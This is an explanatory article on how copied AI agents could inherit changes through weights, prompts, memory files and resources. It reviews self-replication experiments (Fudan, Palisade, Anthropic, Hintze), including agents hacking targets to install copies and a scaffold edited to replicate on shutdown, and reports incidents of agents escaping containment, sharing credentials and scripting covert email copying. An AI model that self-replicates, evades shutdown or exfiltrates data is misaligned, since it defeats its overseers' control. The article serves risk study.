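# How copied AI agents could pass on changes: weights, prompts, memories, merged models and resources

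## What an AI agent could pass on to its copies

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions and stored files that let it act over many steps, for example to run programs, send messages or rent a server. Nearly all of this is computer files, which are easy to copy. An agent that can read its own files and access a second machine could therefore, in principle, set up a working copy there, and that copy could do the same elsewhere. An agent and all the copies descended from it form a lineage.

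In evolutionary biology, a population changes over time without anyone planning it if its members differ, the differences pass to their copies, and the differences affect how many copies follow. For AI agents, inheritance is the least obvious of these three conditions, because an agent consists of several files and some things that aren't files. Depending on which part changed, a change may reach every descendant intact or be lost at the next restart.

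### The parts of an agent

An agent that runs a small online shop might have 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what its model has learned. At two bytes each, they fill a 54-gigabyte file. An adapter, a small set of added weights, changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. The prompt is a page of instructions that the model reads at the start of every session. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, control flow and access to files. The memory files hold text that the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. Outside these files, the agent has an email account, credit with a cloud provider and two rented servers.

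| Part | What a copy receives | How a change gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, if the agent can read it | Fine-tuning (further training), merging with another model, compression |
| Adapter | The whole file, useful only with the same base model | Training a new adapter |
| Prompt | The whole text | Any edit |
| Scaffold | The whole code, which may fail on a different machine | Any edit |
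| Memory files | Everything written up to the moment of copying | The agent's ordinary work |
| Accounts and servers | The passwords, but no second balance and no second server | Earning, spending, losing access |

Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models by sending text, so an agent that runs on such a model doesn't have the weights to pass on. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had to work around this when it tested whether agents could copy themselves. According to the website Live in the Future, the agents that ran on Claude and GPT installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, so each copy had its parent's instructions but Qwen's weights.

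Accounts and servers also differ from the rest because copying an agent doesn't duplicate them. Ten copies can each have the full prompt, but either they share the bank balance or one of them gets all of it.

The table also leaves out whatever the agent is working on at the moment of copying. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and that text is lost when the session ends unless the scaffold saves it.

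### Three conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

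Lewontin's account is useful for software because it requires so little. He specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parents and offspring could come from genes, from material in the cell outside the nucleus, or from culture. He does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The account can therefore apply to copied agents even if nobody identifies their equivalent of a gene and the copies do not compete for servers.

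Lewontin later put the condition about inheritance differently. In the wording of 1985, which the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces, offspring resemble their parents in their traits, and the correlation in reproductive success drops out of that condition. The change matters in practice. A researcher can check whether a copied agent behaves like its parent in an afternoon. Finding out whether the behaviour leads to more descendants means letting the agents reproduce and counting, and an experiment that stops short of this has tested inheritance but not selection. (Some writers think all three conditions already hold: *Darwin’s LLMs*, a blog post, has natural selection shaping today's models, though people still do the copying.)

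Biologists also recognise several systems of inheritance in the same organism. *Evolution in Four Dimensions* (2005), by Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, distinguishes genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic variation. Epigenetic changes affect how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence, behavioural variation passes through learning from others, and symbolic variation passes through language. These categories match the parts of an agent only loosely. An adapter is somewhat like an epigenetic change, since it alters what the base model does without changing its weights, and prompts and memory files are symbolic. The comparison is more useful for showing that one lineage can have several inheritance channels, fast and slow, and that selection could act through any of them.

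### Why variation alone is not enough

Two copies of the shop agent will soon behave differently even if all their files are identical. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws one at random. In a simple example, a copy that runs short of money has a 70% chance of cutting costs and a 30% chance of looking for new customers. Cost-cutters can then afford to make one copy, while customer-seekers can afford two, and each parent shuts down after copying.

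The first copy happens to cut costs. The second happens to look for customers and leaves twice as many descendants. The copies differ in behavior and reproductive success, but the population does not evolve, because both copies' descendants have the same files and look for customers 30% of the time, whatever their parent did. The population grows by a factor of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 per generation, and the expected share of customer-seekers stays at 30%.

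Now suppose the second copy adds a line to its memory file saying that finding customers worked, and that any agent that reads the line looks for customers 90% of the time. Agents with the line leave 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 copies on average, against 1.3 for the rest. If all their copies receive and read the line, agents with it eventually make up nearly the whole population. The original difference was random and became heritable only when the agent wrote it down. A bad lesson would pass to the copies just as reliably, and agents with it would leave fewer copies.

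### Terms for inheritance

Copy fidelity is how closely a copy matches its parent. If each copy is counted as either exact or not, fidelity is the share that are exact. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules and occasionally made mistakes, producing some mutants that did better than the original. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. Copying errors supplied the variation in these experiments. Ordinary software can check the transfer of a weight file and repeat it until the copy matches bit for bit, so variation has to come from somewhere else, such as training or editing. An agent could also make an inexact copy by compressing the weights, rounding each number so that the model fits on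 a smaller machine.

Retention is the probability that a descendant still has a given change after one generation. High fidelity does not guarantee retention. Plant cells contain plastids, small bodies with their own DNA, and a cell can hold a mixture of normal green ones, which carry out photosynthesis, and colourless ones. When the cell divides, each daughter cell receives only some of the plastids, so after enough divisions some patches of the plant have no green ones, even if every plastid copied itself perfectly. Memory files can lose changes in a similar way. Even if a copy receives the whole file, the scaffold can drop a line about customers when it condenses the file a week later to save space.

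The more a change helps an agent get copied, the smaller the fraction of copies that must keep it for it to spread. If a fraction *r* of copies keep the shop agent's note, an agent with the note leaves 1.9 × *r* copies that still have it. When the note is rare, it spreads only if that number exceeds the 1.3 copies left by an agent without it, so *r* must be above about 0.68. If a third of the copies lost the note, its share of the population would fall to zero even though the note is useful.

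Vertical transmission passes a change from parent to copy, as when a seedling gets its parents' genes or a new agent gets its parent's prompt. Horizontal transmission passes a change between individuals that are not parent and copy. Bacteria do this with plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move from one cell to another. The security company CovertSwarm describes a software case in which agents at OpenAI shared techniques and credentials through a common software repository and left notes there for later runs. Horizontal transmission can be fast. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, observes that innovations in human culture spread this way and can transform a population's surroundings within a few generations. Horizontal transmission also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a trait can become common even if its carriers leave no more descendants than others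 do.

In Lamarckian inheritance, an individual passes on changes it acquired during its lifetime. This is rare in biology, but some bacteria that survive a virus store a fragment of its DNA in their own genome, and their daughter cells inherit the resulting immunity. Such inheritance would be routine for AI agents. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill describes in *The AI That Refuses to Die* how the AI company Anthropic tested a version of this. Successive instances of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each received notes on the strategies and failures of the one before.

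In ecological inheritance, organisms pass on altered surroundings or resources, and need not change themselves. The idea comes from work on niche construction, in which organisms modify the environment that then acts on them and their descendants. The standard treatment is *Niche Construction* (2003) by John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman. The usual example is young beavers that grow up behind their parents' dam. The shop agent's copies would similarly inherit a resource if they started out on a server with a year's rent already paid. Rainey cautions that dams and tools can outlast their makers but remain part of the environment, outside the system that produces the offspring. Likewise, a prepaid server helps any agent that has the password, whether or not it is a descendant.

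### What counts as a generation

An AI agent can rewrite its prompt, retrain its weights and replace its scaffold without producing a second agent, whereas a bacterium produces a new generation when it divides. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks it broadly fits today's large language models, whose developers keep retraining and updating them. Improvements accumulate in a way he compares to Lamarckian inheritance, but the models don't reproduce.

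It seems best to count a new generation each time an agent produces another agent that runs separately and could copy itself in turn. If the shop agent edits its prompt forty times and then copies itself once, that is one generation, and the copy inherits all forty edits together. If it overwrites itself with a retrained version, there is only one agent before and one after, so there are no competing variants for selection to act on. If it leaves the old version running beside the new one, the lineage has branched.

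Some cases remain hard to classify. An agent might try ten prompts on itself and keep the best, which is a kind of selection, although it acts on drafts and uses the agent's own test. The Palisade copies that ran on Qwen are another hard case, because they descend from their parents through their instructions but not their weights. Rainey expects both the boundary between evolution and design and the definition of reproduction to stay blurred in replicating AI lineages. For most purposes, it is enough to consider each channel separately.

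### Whether any rogue lineage exists

An agent is "rogue" here if humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it, whatever its motives. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control this way in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That objection is fair where a headline suggests rebellion, but the panel's definition does not require rebellion. A rogue lineage would be self-sustaining only if its members also kept finding machines and making working copies without human help.

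By late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a lineage of copied AI agents, though agents had got out of places where their developers meant to keep them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity into four types and says that two have happened, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment. As of 9 October, Sourbut still considered full escape, which a lineage would need, hypothetical.

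Three days later Anthropic published the experiments that came closest. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models could replicate from end to end in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could manage the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. In the trials that Banyan Hill describes, GLM-5.2 spread through all eight target devices four times out of five, but it installed a smaller model on them rather than a copy of itself. Anthropic estimated that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* points out that none of this establishes that autonomous replication is happening in the real world. On 31 October, Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*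 (2026) still treated it as a future development.

In November, after disruptions at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's belief that a superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another worrying incident, which did not involve replication, in which an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them.

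The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence against a large, easily noticed lineage, but much weaker evidence against a small, inconspicuous one. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found nothing as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. But those transcripts came largely from its own tests and training, so they could not show what somebody else's open-weight model was doing on a neglected server.

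### Questions for each inheritance channel

There is no uncontrolled lineage of copied AI agents to study, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments in which researchers supplied the machines and often decided which variants to keep. Five questions help readers judge what these experiments imply about a lineage without that control.

1. What does the copy inherit? An experiment may pass on weights, text, code or money, and a result for one says little about the others.
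2. How exactly does it inherit it? This covers both copy fidelity and retention.
3. Where does the variation arise: in copying errors, in the agent's own edits, in further training, or in a researcher's choices?
4. How large is the effect on behaviour, and does the change in behaviour alter the number of descendants?
5. What does a copy cost in data, computing power, money and risk of detection?

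The channels differ sharply on the last question. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought that an agent that sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine it broke into would almost certainly be caught. A changed prompt is only a few kilobytes, and if the next machine already has a suitable model, the agent may need to send only the prompt.

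## Copying the weight file: the Fudan and Palisade experiments

The most literal way for an agent to reproduce is to copy its weights, which are usually its largest file. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Palisade Research have each tested whether agents can do this. In the main experiments, both groups told their agents to copy themselves, so the results measure ability and provide little evidence of whether an agent would try unprompted.

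### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. Each agent had a command line and started in a folder with its own scaffold code and weights. Its task was to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial succeeded if a second agent with the same functions was running independently of the first at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10. In three trials the Llama agent never found a way to do it. At times it left out the running model that a copy needs, or started a dummy server in the model's place.

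The weights may not always have been duplicated. In the published log of one successful Qwen trial, the command that copied the agent's files finished in about a second. At 16 bits each, 72 billion weights occupy 144 GB, which normally takes minutes to copy. The replica may have loaded its parent's weight file from the shared disk.

The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), avoided much of this ambiguity. It tested 32 models as agents and required each one to copy itself into a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded seven times. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion weights.

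Two side experiments from 2024 also bear on inheritance. In one, the researchers added a few lines to an agent's start-up code instructing it to replicate when it received a shutdown signal. The agent did so, and the replica's start-up code contained the same lines, so the replica had inherited a change to the scaffold.

In the other, the researchers told an agent to replicate itself and to tell the copy to replicate too. The agent asked its copy to replicate but didn't ask it to pass the instruction on. Unless the copy did so anyway, the chain would end with the grandchild, even if all three agents had identical weights.

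### Palisade's experiments

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which agents had to break into a second machine before copying anything to it. Most runs were between containers on a closed network. The researchers built each target with one easy weakness and no defences, and told the agent which target to attack. A run counted as successful when the model on the target answered requests, whether or not it could make another copy.

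| Agent's model | Model installed on the target | Runs without a refusal | Full control of target | Weights arrived | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
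| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. On these easy targets, nearly all the improvement in the Claude models came from better copying and installing of a model rather than better hacking. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in every run, but then usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but seldom got the model to answer.

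Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. After a successful copy, they saved the target's state and started an attack on another target from it. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. But the rates are low for a self-sustaining lineage. At 9%, an agent would need about 12 attempts to leave more than one working copy on average.

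In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each agent forwarded the original prompt to its copy, and the researchers stopped the chain after three copies. They had set up the machines so that the same target name always led to the next one, so the prompt worked unchanged every time. An uncontrolled lineage would have to find its own targets with powerful enough graphics processors (GPUs). Air and colleagues think finding such targets is probably the main bottleneck, but did not test it at scale.

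### Why a file copy can be exact

The shop agent's 54-gigabyte weight file consists of 432 billion ones and zeros. To copy it, a computer reads each one and writes the same value somewhere else. A faulty connection or a full disk can still damage the copy, and a checksum can detect the damage.

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file gives a seemingly unrelated result. The two machines calculate the checksum separately and compare results. If the numbers match, the files are almost certainly identical, because an accidentally damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing. Every later copy can be checked against the same number, so the hundredth can be as exact as the first.

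The test both groups of researchers used is weaker than a checksum, because a model with a few damaged weights might still answer a greeting. But a matching checksum can't show whether a model on some server belongs to a lineage, since anyone who downloads Qwen3.6-27B in the same format gets files with the same checksums.

### What can still differ

Compressing the weights lets them fit on a smaller machine. At 4 bits each instead of 16, the shop agent's 27 billion weights take 13.5 GB instead of 54 GB, plus a little for scaling factors, which is small enough for the 32 GB of memory on a high-end gaming card. The 122-billion-weight model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight, so it was apparently an 8-bit version already.

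This compression is called quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so many slightly different weights become identical. If the available values are multiples of 0.1, both 0.237 and 0.198 become 0.2, and nobody can recover the originals from the compressed file. The rounding is usually repeatable, so two agents that compress the same file with the same program and settings should get the same result. A lineage's weights change when the file is quantized, but every later copy of the quantized file can be exact.

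Quantization can change a model's behaviour more than accuracy scores suggest. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantized models changed their answers to individual questions while overall accuracy stayed flat. It also lists audits of how often quantized models refuse requests. Whether quantization raises or lowers the refusal rate varies between models and methods, so knowing that a copy is 4-bit isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse more or less than its parent.

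*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures the effects of a different kind of rounding. The experiment left the weights alone and lowered the precision of the cache, where a model stores intermediate results while it processes a conversation. Qwen2.5-72B refused 214 of 320 harmful requests at 16 bits and 222 at 4 bits. Although refusals rose overall, the reported flip rate of 1.4% matches three of the original 214 refusals turning into answers, which would mean that eleven other requests went from answered to refused. Four smaller models lost much more of their safety behaviour, three at 4 bits and one at 2. The shifts changed little when the experimenters added random sampling, so copies of the same model with the same settings should show much the same shift.

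Cache precision is a setting in the inference program, the software that runs the model. A copy with an identical weight file can therefore behave differently if its parent installed a different inference program or left a setting at its default. These differences reach the next generation only if the copy passes on its settings along with the weights. Palisade's replicas had different start-up scripts and configuration formats, and selection could favor some of these if they worked better and later copies reused them.

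Hardware can also change a copy's output, because processors round numbers as they add them. With three digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then the total rounds to 101. Different chips may add in a different order, and the resulting discrepancy can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. The discrepancy comes from the hardware, so a descendant running on the original kind of chip would not have it.

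A missing prompt or memory file could matter more than any of this. Qwen3.5-122B refused Palisade's task in 62% of runs on the first target, none on the second and 78% on the third. Air and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and found that refusals depended partly on it. Without a prompt, a perfect copy of the weights is an ordinary Qwen model that does nothing until it receives a request. The Fudan agents' folder included the prompt and the code that manages the chat history, but that code holds the history in a list while the program runs, so a replica probably started with an empty history.

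### When the offspring runs another model

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so Palisade put Qwen3.5-122B, a scaffold and configuration files on the starting machine and asked the agents to install them. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which Claude set up a working copy of Qwen. Sometimes the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, instead of using the supplied file.

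This substitution was common in earlier tests. Pan and colleagues report that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had agents install GPT-J, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI used Mistral-7B. The Fudan team objected that such a replica might not be able to copy itself, and chose open-weight models partly for this reason.

The Qwen copies received a machine to run on and whatever settings Claude chose, but nothing Claude had learned in training, including its skill at installing models. They could also inherit Claude's prompt, but Palisade counted a run as successful once the copy answered, so the 81% success rate doesn't measure how often the prompt arrived and worked. An edit to the prompt could pass from Claude to Qwen word for word and still have a different effect. For example, a line that makes one model look for customers 90% of the time might make another do so only 50%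 of the time.

If each agent makes two attempts, Opus 4.6, with its 81% success rate, leaves 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 copies on average. Those copies run Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds 19% of the time, so each leaves an average of 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 copies, and the lineage would probably die out. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a Palisade simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls this an upper limit. If the simulator gives every generation Opus's success rate, it also ignores the change of model.

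Downloading the weights can break descent from parent to copy even when both use the same model. Suppose an agent fine-tunes its Qwen weights and then, to save time, has its copy fetch Qwen from Hugging Face. Even if the download is bit-for-bit exact, the copy gets the published version, without the fine-tuning.

### What selection can do with exact copies

Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that replicates by copying its weight file does not evolve, because a perfect copy supplies no variation. This is true of the weights in a lineage that starts from one file, but a population that starts from several different files can still change, because exact copying preserves the differences between them.

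Palisade's success rates for self-copying were 33% with Qwen3.6-27B and 13% with Qwen3.6-35B. If those rates held, and equal numbers of agents on each model made ten attempts to copy themselves and then shut down, each agent would leave an average of 3.3 copies on the first model and 1.3 on the second. After three generations, about 94% of the population would run on Qwen3.6-27B. This is selection, and exact copying makes it efficient because no advantage is lost between generations.

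However, selection can only spread weight files that were there at the start. Suppose nearly every agent now has the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, and the owners of the machines add a defence that this model can't handle. No copy will have weights better suited to the defence than the other copies' until fine-tuning, or deliberate mutation of the kind Hintze tests, produces some.

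## Hintze's self-replicating language models

Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden compared several possible sources of new variation in a November 2026 preprint that is still awaiting peer review. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed the code and checked the results. Most of the models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, whereas the shop agent has 27 billion.

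The preprint lists five ways in which a language model could reproduce:

| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | A file copy | Replicates but, in Hintze's view, can't evolve |
| Retrain from a text "genome" | The genome | Sampling errors | Training a small model | Selected parts adapt and the rest drifts |
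| Use the weights as the genome | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Populations die out, stop mutating or adapt a little |
| Teach a child | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | Billions of tokens and days of GPU time | The genome survives, much of the knowledge doesn't |
| Copy, then fine-tune | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

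For exact copying, Hintze relied on the Fudan experiments.

### A genome made of text

The text genome is a short program. Software that Hintze calls the box takes every genome through the same steps:

1. The box runs the genome, which writes a training script.
2. The script trains a new model, starting from random weights, on a single text: the phrase "Let there be life!" followed by the genome.
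3. The box prompts the new model with that phrase and samples its answer one character at a time. The answer is the genome of the next generation.

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed that self-reproducing machines use a description in these two ways, as instructions to follow and as something to copy. The child receives no weights from its parent. The box runs everything in a sandbox without network access and stops the child from reading its parent's model file, so the child can inherit only through the text.

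A trained model gives the correct next character a high probability, but not quite 100%, so sampling occasionally produces a wrong character, which is a mutation. A model that has memorised its genome better makes fewer errors. Because the genome also contains the training settings, copying accuracy is itself heritable.

The first genome was 1,791 characters long. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The error rate was roughly one character in 5,000. All 17 inexact copies were sterile. In one of them, an error changed the name under which the script saved the new model, so the box couldn't find it.

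*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in von Neumann's scheme, where damage to the copying machinery leaves a machine sterile, but changes to an extra module attached to the machine can pass to its descendants. Hintze's first genome had no extra module. Hintze then added 1,027 characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of the mutant's children carried the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

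### Selection for accurate copying

Hintze started with a deliberately poor copier to see whether selection could improve copying. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A small decoder added up 48 comment lines to produce the model's training settings. A mutation in one of these lines could make the model slightly wider or change its learning rate (how far the weights move at each training step) without breaking the program.

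A population of 100 such models then competed for 16 generations. Each could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on its own training, which left enough for 24 offspring at one trillion each. The box drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. At 5.5% fidelity, 24 offspring include about 1.3 exact copies on average, barely enough to replace the parent. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked.

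By the last generation, copy fidelity had risen to 92%. Two mutations account for the rise. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. One widened the model, and 12 of its carrier's 21 offspring were exact copies. The other raised the learning rate, which brought the number of exact copies to 21 of 25 offspring. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations. Accurate copiers spread because more of their offspring worked, although the box never measured accuracy.

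In an earlier run, the box had instead favored parents that used fewer resources in training. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out one generation later.

Hintze reports only one population that improved in this way, but a larger, peer-reviewed experiment had a similar result. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained 1,000 networks per generation to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a 100-bit description of their own design. Copying errors again served as mutations, and over 6,000 generations the population adapted and its mutation rate evolved. Lethal errors were less of a problem because Shvartzman and Ram had trained a separate network to turn the bits into code so that most small errors did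 little damage.

### Selected content adapts and the rest drifts

Hintze also added content to the genome besides its copying code, and followed three single lineages. At each step a child replaced the parent, even if every child was worse than the parent.

One lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A random table gets about 47% of trials right, and a perfect one has to use a small memory because the player can't tell the two sizes apart at a single glance. The box selected only on game score. After 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one GPU, the lineage had a perfect table.

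Ordinary sampling errors would probably have varied the table too slowly for this. The training script therefore randomised about one letter in 16 of the table in each child's training texts, and left the rest of the genome unchanged. As a result, the child's predictions were less certain for the table than for the code. Hintze also simulated the same search without a language model, and it went about as fast. The experiment is therefore evidence that a language model can carry an adapting text, but not that it adapts the text especially well.

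The other two lineages carried a short story and 100 facts, and selection favoured only efficient and accurate copying. In the story lineage, the resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, while the story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 and its meaning drifted from the original. In the facts lineage, 26 of the 100 lines had changed after 300 generations, and the model answered 84 of the questions instead of all 100. Even with about 99.9% of lines retained per generation, about a quarter are lost over 300 generations. An agent's instructions could degrade in the same way if each copy wrote them out from memory, but copying the file would prevent this.

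### Weights as the genome

Retraining every child takes a lot of compute, so Hintze also tried passing on the parent's weights with small random changes. The model outputs a program that loads the parent's weights, alters a few at random and saves the result as the child. If the model samples a wrong character in that program, the error affects only that parent's reproduction, because only changes to the weights are heritable.

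Each model had 10,761 weights, and the program it wrote also contained a table for the block-catching game. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average. At the lowest rate, about one child in 30 differed from its parent at all.

None of the 400 populations came close to a perfect table. The ancestor got 50% of the trials right, and average scores stalled at 57 to 60%. The best population reached 77%.

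At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, typically after about 1,300 generations. This is a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up in a small population faster than selection removes them. The copying code made up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 characters, so most mutations that changed the program hit the code rather than the table. Lower mutation rates slowed the damage but didn't stop it. At the two lowest rates, the share of models that could reproduce fell from about 90% to 61% at one and 75% at the other.

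Twelve populations at the highest rate escaped in a different way. In each, a mutation led the models to write a comment sign in the middle of the line that alters the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of the line and every child was an exact copy. All twelve arrived at this independently, with the same two characters.

Hintze tried to prevent exact copying by giving any child identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out.

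### Why selection favours fewer mutations

Suppose each model makes ten children, and mutations break one in ten. A model that never mutates then has ten working children, while models that mutate have nine. If the two kinds start out equally common, the kind that never mutates outnumbers the other by about eight to one after 20 generations and by nearly 200 to one after 50.

Rivals that still mutate can catch up by finding improvements. In Hintze's game, each extra trial that a model got right raised its fitness by 20%. But a mutating lineage gets that gain once and loses offspring to lethal mutations in every generation. With the numbers above, it would need a new improvement about every two generations to keep pace. If a model with the improvement then stops mutating, its descendants keep the gain and avoid those losses.

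Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, showed this in populations of small self-replicating computer programs. About 4.6 mutations per program per generation gave the best adaptation over some 15,000 generations. But when programs with that rate competed against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs drove them extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs. Selection can push the mutation rate to zero in software, but not in living organisms, where perfect copying would take too many resources and chance outweighs the small benefit of removing the last few mutations.

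The tendency isn't universal, though. Clune and colleagues found that mutation rates settled near the best value when each improvement was a small step from the last, but fell far too low when a lineage had to pass through several worse versions to reach a better one. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which larger mutations spread when the environment changed faster or more drastically.

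The design of the replicator also matters. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) built small networks that generate random changes for copies of their own weights and pass on a tendency to make large or small changes. The networks had to balance a pole on a cart, and the experimenters reversed the controls twice. All ten populations returned to a perfect score both times. The differences between networks grew after each reversal, then shrank.

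These networks inherited altered weights, as Hintze's did, but they avoided both ways his failed. The experimenters' software copied each parent exactly before adding the changes, so no mutation could break the copying step. It also always added a little noise, so no lineage could stop mutating completely.

### Teaching a child

For a larger model, Hintze returned to the text genome. A text genome can't contain everything a real language model has learned, because the training text is far too long and the model doesn't store it word for word. So the child has to learn from text that its parent produces, a form of distillation.

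The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion weights that its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Hintze fine-tuned it to output a 14,258-character genome. When the box runs this genome, it samples a large body of text from the parent. It then trains a child, which has the same architecture but starts from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child also trains on the genome itself at regular intervals.

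The child model reproduced the genome well. With 2 billion tokens of the parent's text as training data, 13 of 16 sampled offspring genomes worked, and 11 were exact copies. The genome is short and appeared many times in that text, whereas much of the parent's knowledge appeared rarely or not at all.

On seven standard tests, the same child recovered 36% of its parent's margin over chance. If guessing gives 25% and the parent scores 65%, for example, the child would score about 39%. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions where the parent answered 79, and passed 39% of its attempts at easy programming tasks where the parent passed 81%. It solved none of the hard ones. The losses followed a pattern: the child kept half of the facts of which its parent was surest and only a quarter of the others. (A child might also pick up traits that nobody can see in the samples, but Hintze didn't look for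 any.)

Making this child took about two days and $100 to $200 on a rented H200, a data-centre GPU, or three days on a high-end gaming card. Training on more text would help, though it's unclear how much. In Hintze's best-fitting curve, the child levels off at 41% of its parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well. He estimates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take one gaming card four and a half years.

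Hintze expects every further generation to lose more. If each child kept 36% of its parent's margin, a great-grandchild would have less than 5% of the original. He trained only one grandchild, on 100 million tokens, and none of its offspring worked. A child trained directly by the original model on equally little text also had no working offspring, so the grandchild's failure doesn't show that losses had added up over generations.

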